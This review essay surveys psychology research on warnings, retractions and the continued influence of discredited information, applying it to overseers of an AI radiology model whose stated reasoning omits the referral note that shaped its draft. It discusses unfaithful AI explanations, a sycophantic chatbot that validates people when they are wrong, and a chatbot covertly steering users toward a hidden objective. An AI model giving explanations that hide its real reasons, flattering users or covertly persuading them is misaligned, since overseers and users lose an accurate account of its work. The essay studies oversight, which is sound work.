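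People who received these disclosures shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people who didn't. This is the closest any experiment has come to testing a warning about an unfaithful explanation, because the disclosures showed people the chatbot's hidden reason for its advice alongside the reasons it stated. If the effect carried over in full to overseers, warnings would greatly reduce the influence of unfaithful explanations on them.

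There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect from warnings that an explanation is unfaithful. The disclosures told people that the chatbot was working against them, which is far more alarming than learning that a reasoning trace left something out. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when people resisted, so those who pushed back after a disclosure may have faced less pressure, which could account for some of the 78%. Finally, the chatbot served a harmful aim in every conversation. No comparison group received honest advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected good advice as readily once it carried a tag.

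Smith and colleagues took the tags from the plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply. An overseer would rarely have such a plan. They had first tried to identify manipulation from the conversation alone, but two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. A hospital that wanted to tag unfaithful reasoning would face a similar problem, because it may know that some drafts leave out what influenced them without knowing which ones.

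### A warning that changed trust more clearly than judgment

People don't always respond so strongly when they learn what an AI does wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat each person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. For a third group, the banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

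As in the political experiment, identifying the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. But it had no significant effect on how right people thought they were, or on their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. The warning with the extra sentence was no more effective.

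Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence, but their test only partly supports the claim about influence. They planned to say a warning had no meaningful effect only if the 95% confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The sycophancy warning failed this test on both outcomes, because the intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 in how far people thought they were in the right and up to 0.17 in willingness to repair. The longer warning met the test for willingness to repair but not for feeling in the right.

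The sycophancy warning also had similar estimated effects on trust and influence. It reduced perceived objectivity by a significant 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08. Both effects could be real and about equally small. Because everyone talked to the sycophantic chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

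Still, an effect of around 0.1 is much smaller than the 0.25 standard deviations in the political experiment. The political notice was more definite, since it stated the position that the chatbot had orders to argue for. The sycophancy banner described only what the chatbot "may" do, so people had to work out whether it was doing so in their case. The sycophantic chatbot was also telling people something they probably wanted to hear. An overseer near the end of a long shift might similarly welcome a draft that says the scan is clear.

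The evidence so far suggests that a disclosure has more effect when it points out something people hadn't noticed. People already knew what the AI labels disclosed. The gender bias was visible on the chart, and disclosing it didn't reduce the explanations' effect. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their interface on 12 volunteers, the chatbot was often so blatant that the volunteers recognised the manipulation themselves, and the disclosures added little. If so, a warning that an explanation isn't what produced the answer should work fairly well, at least with people who assume otherwise, like some of the ChatGPT users whom Kim and colleagues observed.

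### How much discounting is enough?

People can take a warning seriously and still discount too little. Suppose a valuer who earns more from high valuations puts a house at £500,000, when an unbiased valuer would have said £440,000. A buyer who has been told about the incentive takes off £20,000. That adjustment is in the right direction, but the buyer's estimate is still £40,000 too high, because the buyer knows that the valuation is biased but not by how much.

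Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on professional advice in which people who had read an adviser's conflict-of-interest disclosure still gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A patient might go along with a doctor's recommendation to avoid seeming to accuse the doctor of greed. An overseer has less reason to worry about offending software, so that pressure may matter less with AI. A human adviser might also exaggerate more after a disclosure, expecting the client to discount the advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't do this deliberately, because its server received no information about which notice a person had seen.

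In one respect, though, the overseer is worse off than the house buyer, who knows that the valuation is probably too high. An overseer who is told that a model's explanations are unfaithful learns neither the size nor the direction of the error. The hidden influence might have pushed the draft towards "no acute haemorrhage", towards a false alarm, or towards the right answer. The overseer therefore doesn't know how to adjust the answer, and can only give the explanation less weight and look for other evidence. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations also showed the case against the answer, which at least gives people arguments to weigh, so they don't have to guess how much to discount the explanation.

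An organisation could measure the missing size and direction of an influence it suspects. The hospital might take 1,000 past scans marked "routine follow-up", run the model again without the note, and count how many drafts changed. If 30 drafts changed from "no acute haemorrhage" to a suspected bleed and two changed the other way, the radiologists would know how often the note changes a draft and in which direction, even though the six lines of reasoning never mention it.

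## Why would a discredited explanation keep its influence?

People who keep taking an AI's advice after learning what is wrong with it may have decided that the advice still has some value. But people also keep using information after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. If this effect extends to AI explanations, an overseer could understand and believe a warning but still reason from the explanation.

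### The warehouse fire

The standard demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 University of Michigan students the story as 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. Their much-cited 1994 paper includes an experiment with the same design.

1. In the fifth message, two groups read that a closet in the warehouse had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders.
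2. Both groups later read a police investigator's report that the closet had been empty. One group read it straight away, as the sixth message, and the other as the twelfth.
3. A control group never read about the paint and gas. They learned in the fifth message that the closet was empty.
4. Everyone wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts, ten that called for inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and two about whether they had noticed a correction.

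A coder who didn't know which group each student was in counted the inferences consistent with careless storage of flammable materials. These were answers that mentioned the paint or gas, blamed carelessness, or referred to the closet without noting that it was empty.

| Average per student | Corrected straight away | Corrected later | Never read about the paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fitted careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
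| Mentions of paint or gas as if they had been there | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Forgetting the correction can't explain these results. Everyone who read the correction later recalled it, as did 91% of those who read it straight away, and excluding the few who didn't recall it didn't change the pattern. The students who read it straight away had almost no time to draw inferences from the false information first, so they probably drew many of them after learning that it was false.

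The control group scored 1.3, which shows that some people blame carelessness without any prompting. The effect of the false story is therefore only the two or three extra inferences that the other groups made.

The influence of a discredited explanation may also be smaller than the early experiments suggested. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false claim about paint and gas. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave these answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 in the control group. An even spread would have given them 15. The standardised difference was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment, though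 with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

### A gap in the story, or a correction that doesn't come to mind

Psychologists have two main accounts of the effect, and both could be partly right. According to the first, readers build a causal model of an event as they read. In the warehouse story, a short circuit sets off the paint and gas, which explains the explosions and toxic fumes. The correction removes the paint and gas without replacing them, so the explosions no longer have a cause. When asked about the explosions, the reader falls back on the paint and gas, the only cause available, because a complete but wrong story satisfies them more than a correct one with a gap.

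In the other account, the failure happens when the reader makes a judgment. The reader has stored both the claim and the correction. A question about explosions automatically brings the gas cylinders to mind, but recalling that there weren't any takes deliberate effort. If that effort fails, the reader answers from the claim alone.

| | Gap in the causal model | Failure to retrieve the correction |
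|---|---|---|
| Which false information should persist | Information that explains something | Information that comes easily to mind |
| People who have the correction in mind as they judge | Still influenced | Much less influenced |
| People who find out only after reading that the source was unreliable | Little affected by finding out | Less influenced by the source's claim |

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested the first prediction by moving the paint and gas in the story to a shop across the street, where they couldn't have caused the fire. Students who read this version made 1.13 inferences on average that fitted the false story, although 80% remembered what the shop sold. Those who read that the materials were in the closet made 3.88, or 3.40 if they also read the correction. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough to produce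 the effect.

In a second experiment, a correction alone reduced the number of these inferences only slightly, from 4.32 to 4.14. When investigators in the story had also found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson, the number fell to 2.60, close to the 2.10 among students who had read only about the arson. This fits the gap account, since the rags gave the fire another cause. But these students still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 for those who had never read about them, so filling the gap didn't remove all traces of the false claim.

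An experiment by Anne Hamby and colleagues, described in *Why we continue to believe false information* (Willmot, 2019), also supports the gap account. Participants read about a man whose medicine failed after he took it with lemonade. They were told that citrus drinks stop the medicine working, and later that this was untrue. A day later, they were more likely to blame the lemonade if the story had given no other reason for the failure, even though most remembered the correction.

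The retrieval account does not easily explain the results of *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024). Participants read mock social media posts that accused fictional candidates of misconduct and then refuted the accusations. They rated these candidates about half a standard deviation lower than candidates whom nobody had accused. They gave the ratings immediately after reading the refutation, when they could hardly have forgotten it. Among candidates whose posts the participant later recognised correctly, the difference was still 0.33 and 0.41 standard deviations in the two experiments.

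Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the two accounts against each other more directly in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They gave 435 people a report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a poor one. Some participants learned the reporter's background before reading each statement, and others only after they had answered questions about how they understood the event.

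The reporters' credibility affected people's final judgments only if people knew about it before reading the statements. The retrieval account predicts that learning about it afterward should also help, because people could still use the information when they judged. But Hey and colleagues waited 45 minutes before asking for the judgments so that any short-lived effect of the late information would wear off. The experiment doesn't show whether late information would help overseers who decide within minutes of reading an explanation, as they often do.

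### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reported a similar effect, called belief perseverance, years earlier. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given good scores still rated their own ability higher than those given bad ones. People who had only watched also kept their impressions of the participants.

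*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether explaining a false finding makes it harder to give up. Sixty students read about two firefighters, one who took risks and one who was cautious. Half read that the risk-taker was the successful one, and half read that the cautious one was. Some students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. Two-thirds of the students, including all who had written an explanation, learned that the researchers had invented both firefighters. Finally, all the students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions.

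The table shows the predicted percentage for good firefighters minus that for bad ones. A positive number means the student linked risk-taking with success.

| | Had read that the risk-taker succeeded | Had read that the cautious one succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, without having written an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
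| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

About 45% of the gap remained after students learned that the evidence was invented, and about 84% remained if they had also written an explanation. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten students. Writing an explanation had a statistically significant effect on two of the three measures, and on all three combined.

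The students had understood, but they told the researchers that the cases were irrelevant because the link they had read about seemed to be the true one anyway. One student whose cases had favoured risk-takers doubted the experiment would work, since "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although other students had just come to believe that it was negative.

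Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some persistence of this kind may be reasonable. An invented case can draw attention to a real mechanism or remind someone of good evidence they already had. But the two groups reached opposite conclusions from invented evidence, so at least one must have been wrong.

### What this suggests about AI explanations

This research suggests that the influence of an AI explanation should be hard to remove, because the explanation gives people a ready-made causal account. This is an inference, since none of the experiments used an AI's explanation of its own answer.

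The six lines of reasoning in the radiologist's draft explain both why the scan is probably clear and why the model reported that it is clear. A warning about unfaithfulness undermines the second explanation and offers no replacement. If asked whether the model would have noticed a bleed at the back of the brain, the warned radiologist might still say yes, because the model "went through every region". This would be like blaming the gas cylinders for the explosions, since the warning has removed the reason to think that the model's inspection produced the report. Telling the radiologist that the referral note influenced the report would provide the missing explanation, much as the petrol-soaked rags did.

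Researchers could easily miss such an effect if they only asked people directly what they believed. In the first of the 1993 experiments, about 65% of the students referred at some point to the paint or gas as if it had been in the warehouse, but only 13% named it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. The difference shows that people can use a piece of information in their reasoning without offering it as their explanation. The 13% doesn't show that the correction worked, because these figures include students who never read one.

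The effect of writing an explanation may carry over less well to overseers, who usually read explanations rather than devise their own as Anderson and colleagues' students did. In an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, students who had written a general reason for the link held on to their belief in it more than those who had only restated the two cases. An AI explanation usually supplies general reasons, but reading them may not have the same effect as thinking of them. A radiologist who has to justify the draft to a colleague would be closer to the students' position.

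### Believing that a video is fake and using it anyway

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, warned people before they saw the false information, and then asked whether they believed the warning. This helps to distinguish people who are still influenced because they think the warning is wrong from people who accept the warning but use the information anyway.

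The first two experiments used a deepfake, a video altered or generated with AI, in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. The specific warning was that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Only the second experiment included a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Afterwards, viewers rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

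| | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (275 people) | Experiment 3 (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, with noise covering the confession | −0.40 | −0.29 | Not tested |
| Guilt, genuine video without a warning | Not tested | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Guilt, deepfake with the specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Guilt, among warned people who thought the deepfake was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
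| Share of those people who judged the person guilty because of the video | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |

The last two rows for Experiment 2 also include people who saw the general warning. When noise covered the confession, only 10% to 12% of viewers judged the official guilty because of the video.

In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated guilt at 2.14. With the rating for the covered confession as the baseline, the specific warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. Some of the remaining influence came from people who didn't believe the warning. Depending on the experiment, between 18% and 40% of the people who received it did not say that the video was fake. But about half of those who did think it was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

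That figure of half probably overstates how many people were fully convinced by the warning and still influenced. Those counted as believing it seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake has reason to give it a little weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also point out that the official was fictional. Some viewers may have taken the confession as showing what he had done in the story, as they would when watching a film.

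People who thought the video was fake cited something in the video, such as visual defects, more often than they cited the warning. An unfaithful explanation may have no visible defects, so overseers might be less likely to believe a warning about it.

The general warning lowered the guilt rating for the deepfake to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered the rating for the genuine video, from 2.18 to 1.49. As in the experiments on general warnings about AI, some of the apparent benefit came from people becoming more suspicious in general.

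### When people discount false information completely

Corrections sometimes work almost perfectly. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. The one damning statement was that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head or cut down his neighbours' beloved tree. Some participants later read a retraction of that statement, while a control group read a neutral statement instead.

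The next table shows how much the accusation raised participants' scores, compared with the control group, on a seven-point measure of how much they used it in later answers about John.

| Accusation | Not retracted | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| The affair | +3.69 | +0.23 |
| Kicking the dog | +4.22 | +0.49 |
| Cutting down the tree | +3.74 | +0.02 |

The retractions removed between 88% and 99% of the accusations' influence, and the remainder was statistically significant only for the accusation involving the dog. Mickelberg and colleagues describe the other two accusations as fully discounted, but their tests couldn't rule out a small remaining effect.

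Mickelberg and colleagues added a fact to the story for each accusation to explain, such as John taking the dog to the vet for a head injury. Retracting an accusation therefore left a gap, so the gap account doesn't explain why these retractions worked so well. In pilot ratings, the link between accusation and fact was strongest for the tree, the accusation with the least remaining influence, and weakest for the dog. A gap in the story is therefore not enough to predict when false information will persist. Cohen and colleagues' participants also judged people, and refuted accusations did affect their ratings, so whether retractions work doesn't simply depend on whether people are judging someone or explaining an event.

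Disbelief in the retraction explains part of the effect in other studies. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the retracted claim had notably more influence on people who said they didn't believe the retraction. Excluding people who had forgotten the retraction made no difference in that research. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes an experiment in which retractions from trustworthy sources did not reduce people's reliance on false information, which Ecker and Antonio (2021), who ran the experiment, attributed to scepticism about the retractions. In the newer study's own data, though, belief in the original claim predicted reliance better than belief in the retraction did, at least when the retraction came from an expert or a trustworthy source.

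An overseer who doubts a warning is not irrational to keep relying on the explanation. A hospital could address this doubt by showing its radiologists cases where changing the referral note changed the AI's draft but not its stated reasons. These cases would help less with a radiologist who already believes the warning but still reasons from the explanation.

### Where the comparison with retractions breaks down

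Unlike a retraction, a warning that an explanation is unfaithful doesn't mean that any stated fact is false, only that the stated reasons may not be the AI's real ones. In the warehouse study, readers who learn that the closet was empty have no grounds for blaming the gas cylinders. But a radiologist who has been warned can still check the observations in the AI's six-line explanation and rightly count them as evidence. If an experiment were scored like the warehouse study, that radiologist would seem to be still influenced by a discredited explanation.

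Anderson and colleagues could argue that a belief based wholly on invented evidence should return to where it started once that evidence is discredited. That standard doesn't fit an overseer's belief in an AI's answer, which may also rest on the AI's record or on facts the overseer has checked.

The warnings also differ in how definite they are. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning was about the video people were about to watch, and the police investigator's message was about one closet. An organisation usually knows only that some of its model's explanations are unfaithful. If an overseer has good reason to think most of the explanations are faithful, it makes sense to keep giving a particular explanation some weight, even as an account of what the model did.

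Memory may matter less for overseers than it did for the students, who couldn't turn back to the police message. A radiologist can have the scan, the reasoning and the warning on the same screen. That makes retrieval failure less likely, though the gap in the causal account remains. A radiologist who heard about unfaithful explanations at a training session in March and reads a draft in June has to rely on memory, much as the students did.

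## What makes a warning or correction work better?

Corrections removed nearly all of the false claim's influence in the experiments about John but left much of it in the warehouse experiments. Differences like this can come partly from what a correction contains and when people read it. The most effective corrections usually address one claim and explain what is wrong with it, whereas a warning about AI reasoning normally comes in advance and covers every output.

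### Less trust in AI, but much the same conclusions

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 US adults in total. In the first, participants read a one-sided article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. One group first read a 174-word passage on why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Another saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article, and a control group read about a retiring radio host instead. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trusting AI-generated information.

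The second experiment used a new article full of invented experts and statistics. One group first read a longer warning that AI tools can invent evidence and attribute it to real or fake experts, as this article did. Another group had no advance warning but afterwards read a 77-word rebuttal, which summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. A further group read both the warning and the rebuttal.

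The table gives effects in standard deviations, compared with people who read only the AI article. Most figures are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| | Fall in general trust in AI | Fall in agreement with the article's position | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, disclaimer | Not significant | 0.07 | 10% |
| Experiment 1, advance warning | 0.43 | 0.07 | 11% |
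| Experiment 2, advance warning | 0.38 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Experiment 2, later rebuttal | Not significant | 0.36 | 43% |
| Experiment 2, both | 0.72 | 0.65 | 76% |

The advance warning lowered trust in AI both times, but neither fall in agreement was statistically significant. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers became sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The article was also about as persuasive when it carried a human author's name, so its influence probably came more from its arguments, which readers still have in mind after a warning lowers their trust in AI.

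The advance warning may have had some effect. Averaged over the two experiments, it reduced agreement by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.36). In the second experiment, the rebuttal had a significant effect and the warning did not, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

About a quarter of the article's influence remained after the warning and rebuttal together, although the paper says they eliminated it. The data are compatible with anything from none to roughly half remaining. The rebuttal may have worked partly by giving people new arguments against trickle-down economics, which could have lowered their agreement with it even if they had never read the article. Because nobody read an accurate AI article, the experiments can't show whether any of the measures helped people tell good AI output from bad.

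### Practice in spotting AI errors

The advance warning was a form of inoculation, which prepares people for misleading material before they see it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes passive inoculation, which gives people a counterargument, from active inoculation, which asks them to come up with their own.

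Warnings may work better when they include an activity. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before reading the misleading article, some people read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others read the explanation and did an educational activity. Both warnings lowered general trust in AI and reduced the article's effect on beliefs, but neither eliminated that effect. The warning with the activity had larger effects. The benefit of the explanation alone doesn't necessarily contradict Spearing and colleagues, whose second experiment found a non-significant effect in the same direction.

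*AI-Podcast Misinformation*, a companion experiment with 500 people, presented the sunscreen claims as an AI-generated podcast. This time only the plain explanation significantly reduced general trust in AI, but both versions weakened the podcast's effect on beliefs. A warning can therefore lower trust or change what people conclude without clearly doing both.

Most inoculation research concerns ordinary misinformation and teaches people to recognise a technique, such as emotional manipulation. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026) tested a 19-second video about emotional manipulation on Instagram users in the UK. The video improved recognition of manipulation by 21 percentage points, and the benefit lasted five months. But recognising a technique in a test is easier than noticing it unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation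 in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inoculation improves the harder skill and found little benefit.

The protection can also fade. In five experiments with 11,759 people, summarised in Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, the effects weakened over time unless reinforced. Most of the studies pooled in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* would miss this, because 35 of the 42 measured the effect immediately. Only 12 reported how well people's credibility ratings separated true information from false.

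A more basic problem with this kind of preparation is that radiologists would have no sign to look for. People can learn to spot emotional language in a post, but a reasoning trace that omits a referral note doesn't show that anything is missing.

### A reason to distrust the source of a particular claim

Discrediting a source can work well when the criticism concerns the claim at hand. In the first experiment in *Don't believe them!* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), 292 people read five fictional news reports. One quoted a health researcher saying that a drug called Cendexyl relieved menopause symptoms. In different versions, a gynaecologist then called the claim false, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or did both. Participants later answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover Cendexyl. Higher scores mean more reliance on the false claim.

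| Version of the report | Score (0 to 10) | Share of the claim's influence left |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | 0% |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 100% |
| Source discredited | 5.17 | 38% |
| Claim corrected | 4.62 | 18% |
| Both | 4.17 | 2% |

Discrediting the source removed 62% of the claim's influence, compared with 11% and 30% for the advance warnings about AI. Several differences could explain the gap. The criticism came straight after the claim and included a reason why this source might be wrong about this subject. It also included an instruction to disregard the information, which some readers may have just followed.

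The effect of a warning may also depend on whether a claim rests only on trust in its source. Readers had only the researcher's word that Cendexyl worked, so once they doubted the researcher, they had little reason to believe it. The article on trickle-down economics offered arguments, which readers could still find convincing after they stopped trusting the source. The six lines in the radiologist's draft probably contain both kinds of claim. "I examined every region" rests on the model's word, while "the ventricles are symmetrical" describes something on the scan. If people treat AI explanations in the same way, a warning should reduce their belief in the first statement more than in the second, which would be the right response.

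Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, with 564 people, compared discrediting a source for a history of false claims with discrediting it for a conflict of interest. When the source was a person, the history of false claims was more damaging, leaving about 30% of the claim's influence, compared with 44% for the conflict of interest. When the source was a media outlet, the figures were 42% for the history of false claims and 37% for the conflict of interest, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the conflict of interest to be more damaging because it is a more specific reason for doubt.

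This is fairly encouraging for warnings about AI. A hospital can't tell its radiologists what influenced each draft, but it could tell them that the model's stated reasons have often not been the real ones, which resembles a poor track record. We don't know whether people would judge a model the way they judge a person or the way they judge a magazine.

### Warning people about their own mistake

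A warning can also describe the mistake the reader is likely to make. In an earlier experiment that Spearing and colleagues cite, 125 psychology students read 14 short messages about a minibus crash. The fourth described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home. For four of the five groups, the eleventh message retracted this.

One of those groups first read a general warning that the media don't always check their facts. Another first read that people tend to keep using information after it has been retracted, saw two real examples, and was asked not to do the same. A third group got no warning, but its retraction added that the passengers were really college hockey players coming home from a victory party. Everyone then answered questions such as why the rescuers had struggled to get people out, and a scorer counted the answers that assumed the passengers were elderly.

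| What the students read | Average references to elderly passengers | Share of the level without a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 | 100% |
| Retraction | 4.04 | 80% |
| Retraction and general warning | 3.36 | 66% |
| Retraction and warning about continued influence | 2.12 | 42% |
| Retraction and hockey players | 2.22 | 44% |
| Retraction, hockey players and warning about continued influence | 1.04 | 22% |

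The last row comes from a second experiment, in which students who read the warning about continued influence but no retraction averaged 4.64 references. Of the 42 students in the last row, 17 still referred to elderly passengers at least once, even with all three measures.

In the first experiment, neither the retraction alone nor adding the general warning made a significant difference, though each group had only 25 students. The warning about continued influence clearly helped, about as much as supplying the hockey players. Students who received it didn't write less or remember fewer of the true facts, so they weren't simply becoming wary of the whole story.

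An organisation could give overseers a similar warning without knowing anything about a particular output. It might tell them that people often keep using an AI's stated reasons after learning that those reasons may not be the real ones. But such a warning probably works only when a specific statement has been retracted. Students in the second experiment who read the warning without a retraction made almost as many references to elderly passengers (4.64) as students in the first experiment who read neither (5.06). Nothing in the messages gave them a reason to doubt that the passengers were elderly. A radiologist who is told only that some explanations are unfaithful has some reason for doubt, but doesn't know which statements to disregard.

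### Before or after, brief or detailed

Corrections given after misinformation tend to work better than warnings given before it. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 tests of attempts to correct misinformation. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect. The correlation was 0.38 for rebuttals and 0.16 for forewarnings. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* also found debunking more effective than prebunking, though both reduced people's reliance on the misinformation.

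These comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing, because a rebuttal usually addresses the particular claim, which a forewarning often can't do. Spearing and colleagues' experiments don't isolate it either, because the advance message was about AI and the later one was about economics. No group read the economic criticisms first or the passage about AI last.

There is better evidence that detail helps. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracín and colleagues found that a detailed counter-message persuades people more than just labelling the information as wrong, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reaches a similar conclusion in its research overview, and adds that a replacement explanation should account for as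 much as the original did and be about as complex. By that standard, "the model was influenced by something else" is a poor replacement for a six-line explanation about the regions of the brain.

In Walter and Murphy's analysis, corrections had an effect size of 0.48 for misinformation invented by researchers but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Nearly all the experiments above used invented material, so they may overstate how well corrections work in practice.

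Researchers also disagree about whether such averages mean much. Chan and Albarracin's earlier meta-analysis found no reliable average benefit from correcting science misinformation, and they respond to its critics in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) uses the topic to argue against meta-analytic averages in general, partly because they almost always include badly designed studies.

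### How labels can work while influence remains

Findings on warning labels seem much more encouraging than findings on continued influence. Martel and Rand (*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, 2023) reviewed studies of labels on social media posts that fact-checkers had judged inaccurate, and concluded that the labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. But Walter and Tukachinsky (*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, 2020) found across 32 studies that corrections do not entirely remove the influence of misinformation.

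Studies of labels and studies of continued influence can both be right, because they compare different groups. Studies of labels mostly test whether a label makes people believe a false claim less, while studies of continued influence test whether people who have read a correction still differ from people who never saw the claim. The Cendexyl experiment made both comparisons. The correction lowered the score from 6.87 to 4.62, but people who had never read the false claim scored 4.11, so some influence remained.

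The effect that remained after a correction was small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky found a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was only just significant. The size varied widely, though, and nearly half a standard deviation remained after the rebuttal in Spearing and colleagues' experiment. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. All three could apply to a radiologist who has read persuasive reasoning from a respected product for months before hearing that it may be unfaithful.

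The wording of a label also matters. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first experiment, labeling the image "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false", although the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label with the message that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

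The label "AI-generated" describes how an image was made, much as a warning about unfaithfulness concerns how a model produced an answer. The comparison probably makes the unfaithfulness warning look stronger than it is, because an AI-generated photograph of an arrest is no evidence that the arrest took place, whereas an answer with an unfaithful explanation may well be right.

Labels from fact-checkers have a further advantage because somebody has already checked the post. Participants in the 21 experiments in Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) saw true and false posts, with labels on a high proportion of the false ones. Anyone who believed the labels could tell many false posts from true ones without judging the content. A notice under every AI answer doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. But when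 only some of the false items are labelled, people may assume that somebody has checked the rest. If a hospital tagged the few drafts whose reasoning it knew to be unfaithful, its radiologists might trust the untagged ones more than they should.

### What a comparable warning about AI reasoning would need

A warning modelled on the corrections that worked best would address a single draft, state what its reasoning left out and give the more likely cause. For the head scan, it might read: "The model reported no haemorrhage largely because the referral note said 'routine follow-up'. Without the note, it reported a possible bleed at the back of the brain in eight runs out of ten. Do not rely on the six lines to explain its answer." The radiologist would then have another explanation for the answer and know where to look on the scan. No known experiment has tested a warning like this on overseers,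 so the idea that it would work better than a general notice is inferred from research on news stories and social media posts.

A full rebuttal was the most effective single measure in two of these experiments, but it is seldom possible in oversight because it requires knowing the correct answer. The hospital would have to tell the radiologist that the scan does show a bleed. If it knew that, it could correct the draft and would not need to warn anyone about the reasoning behind it.

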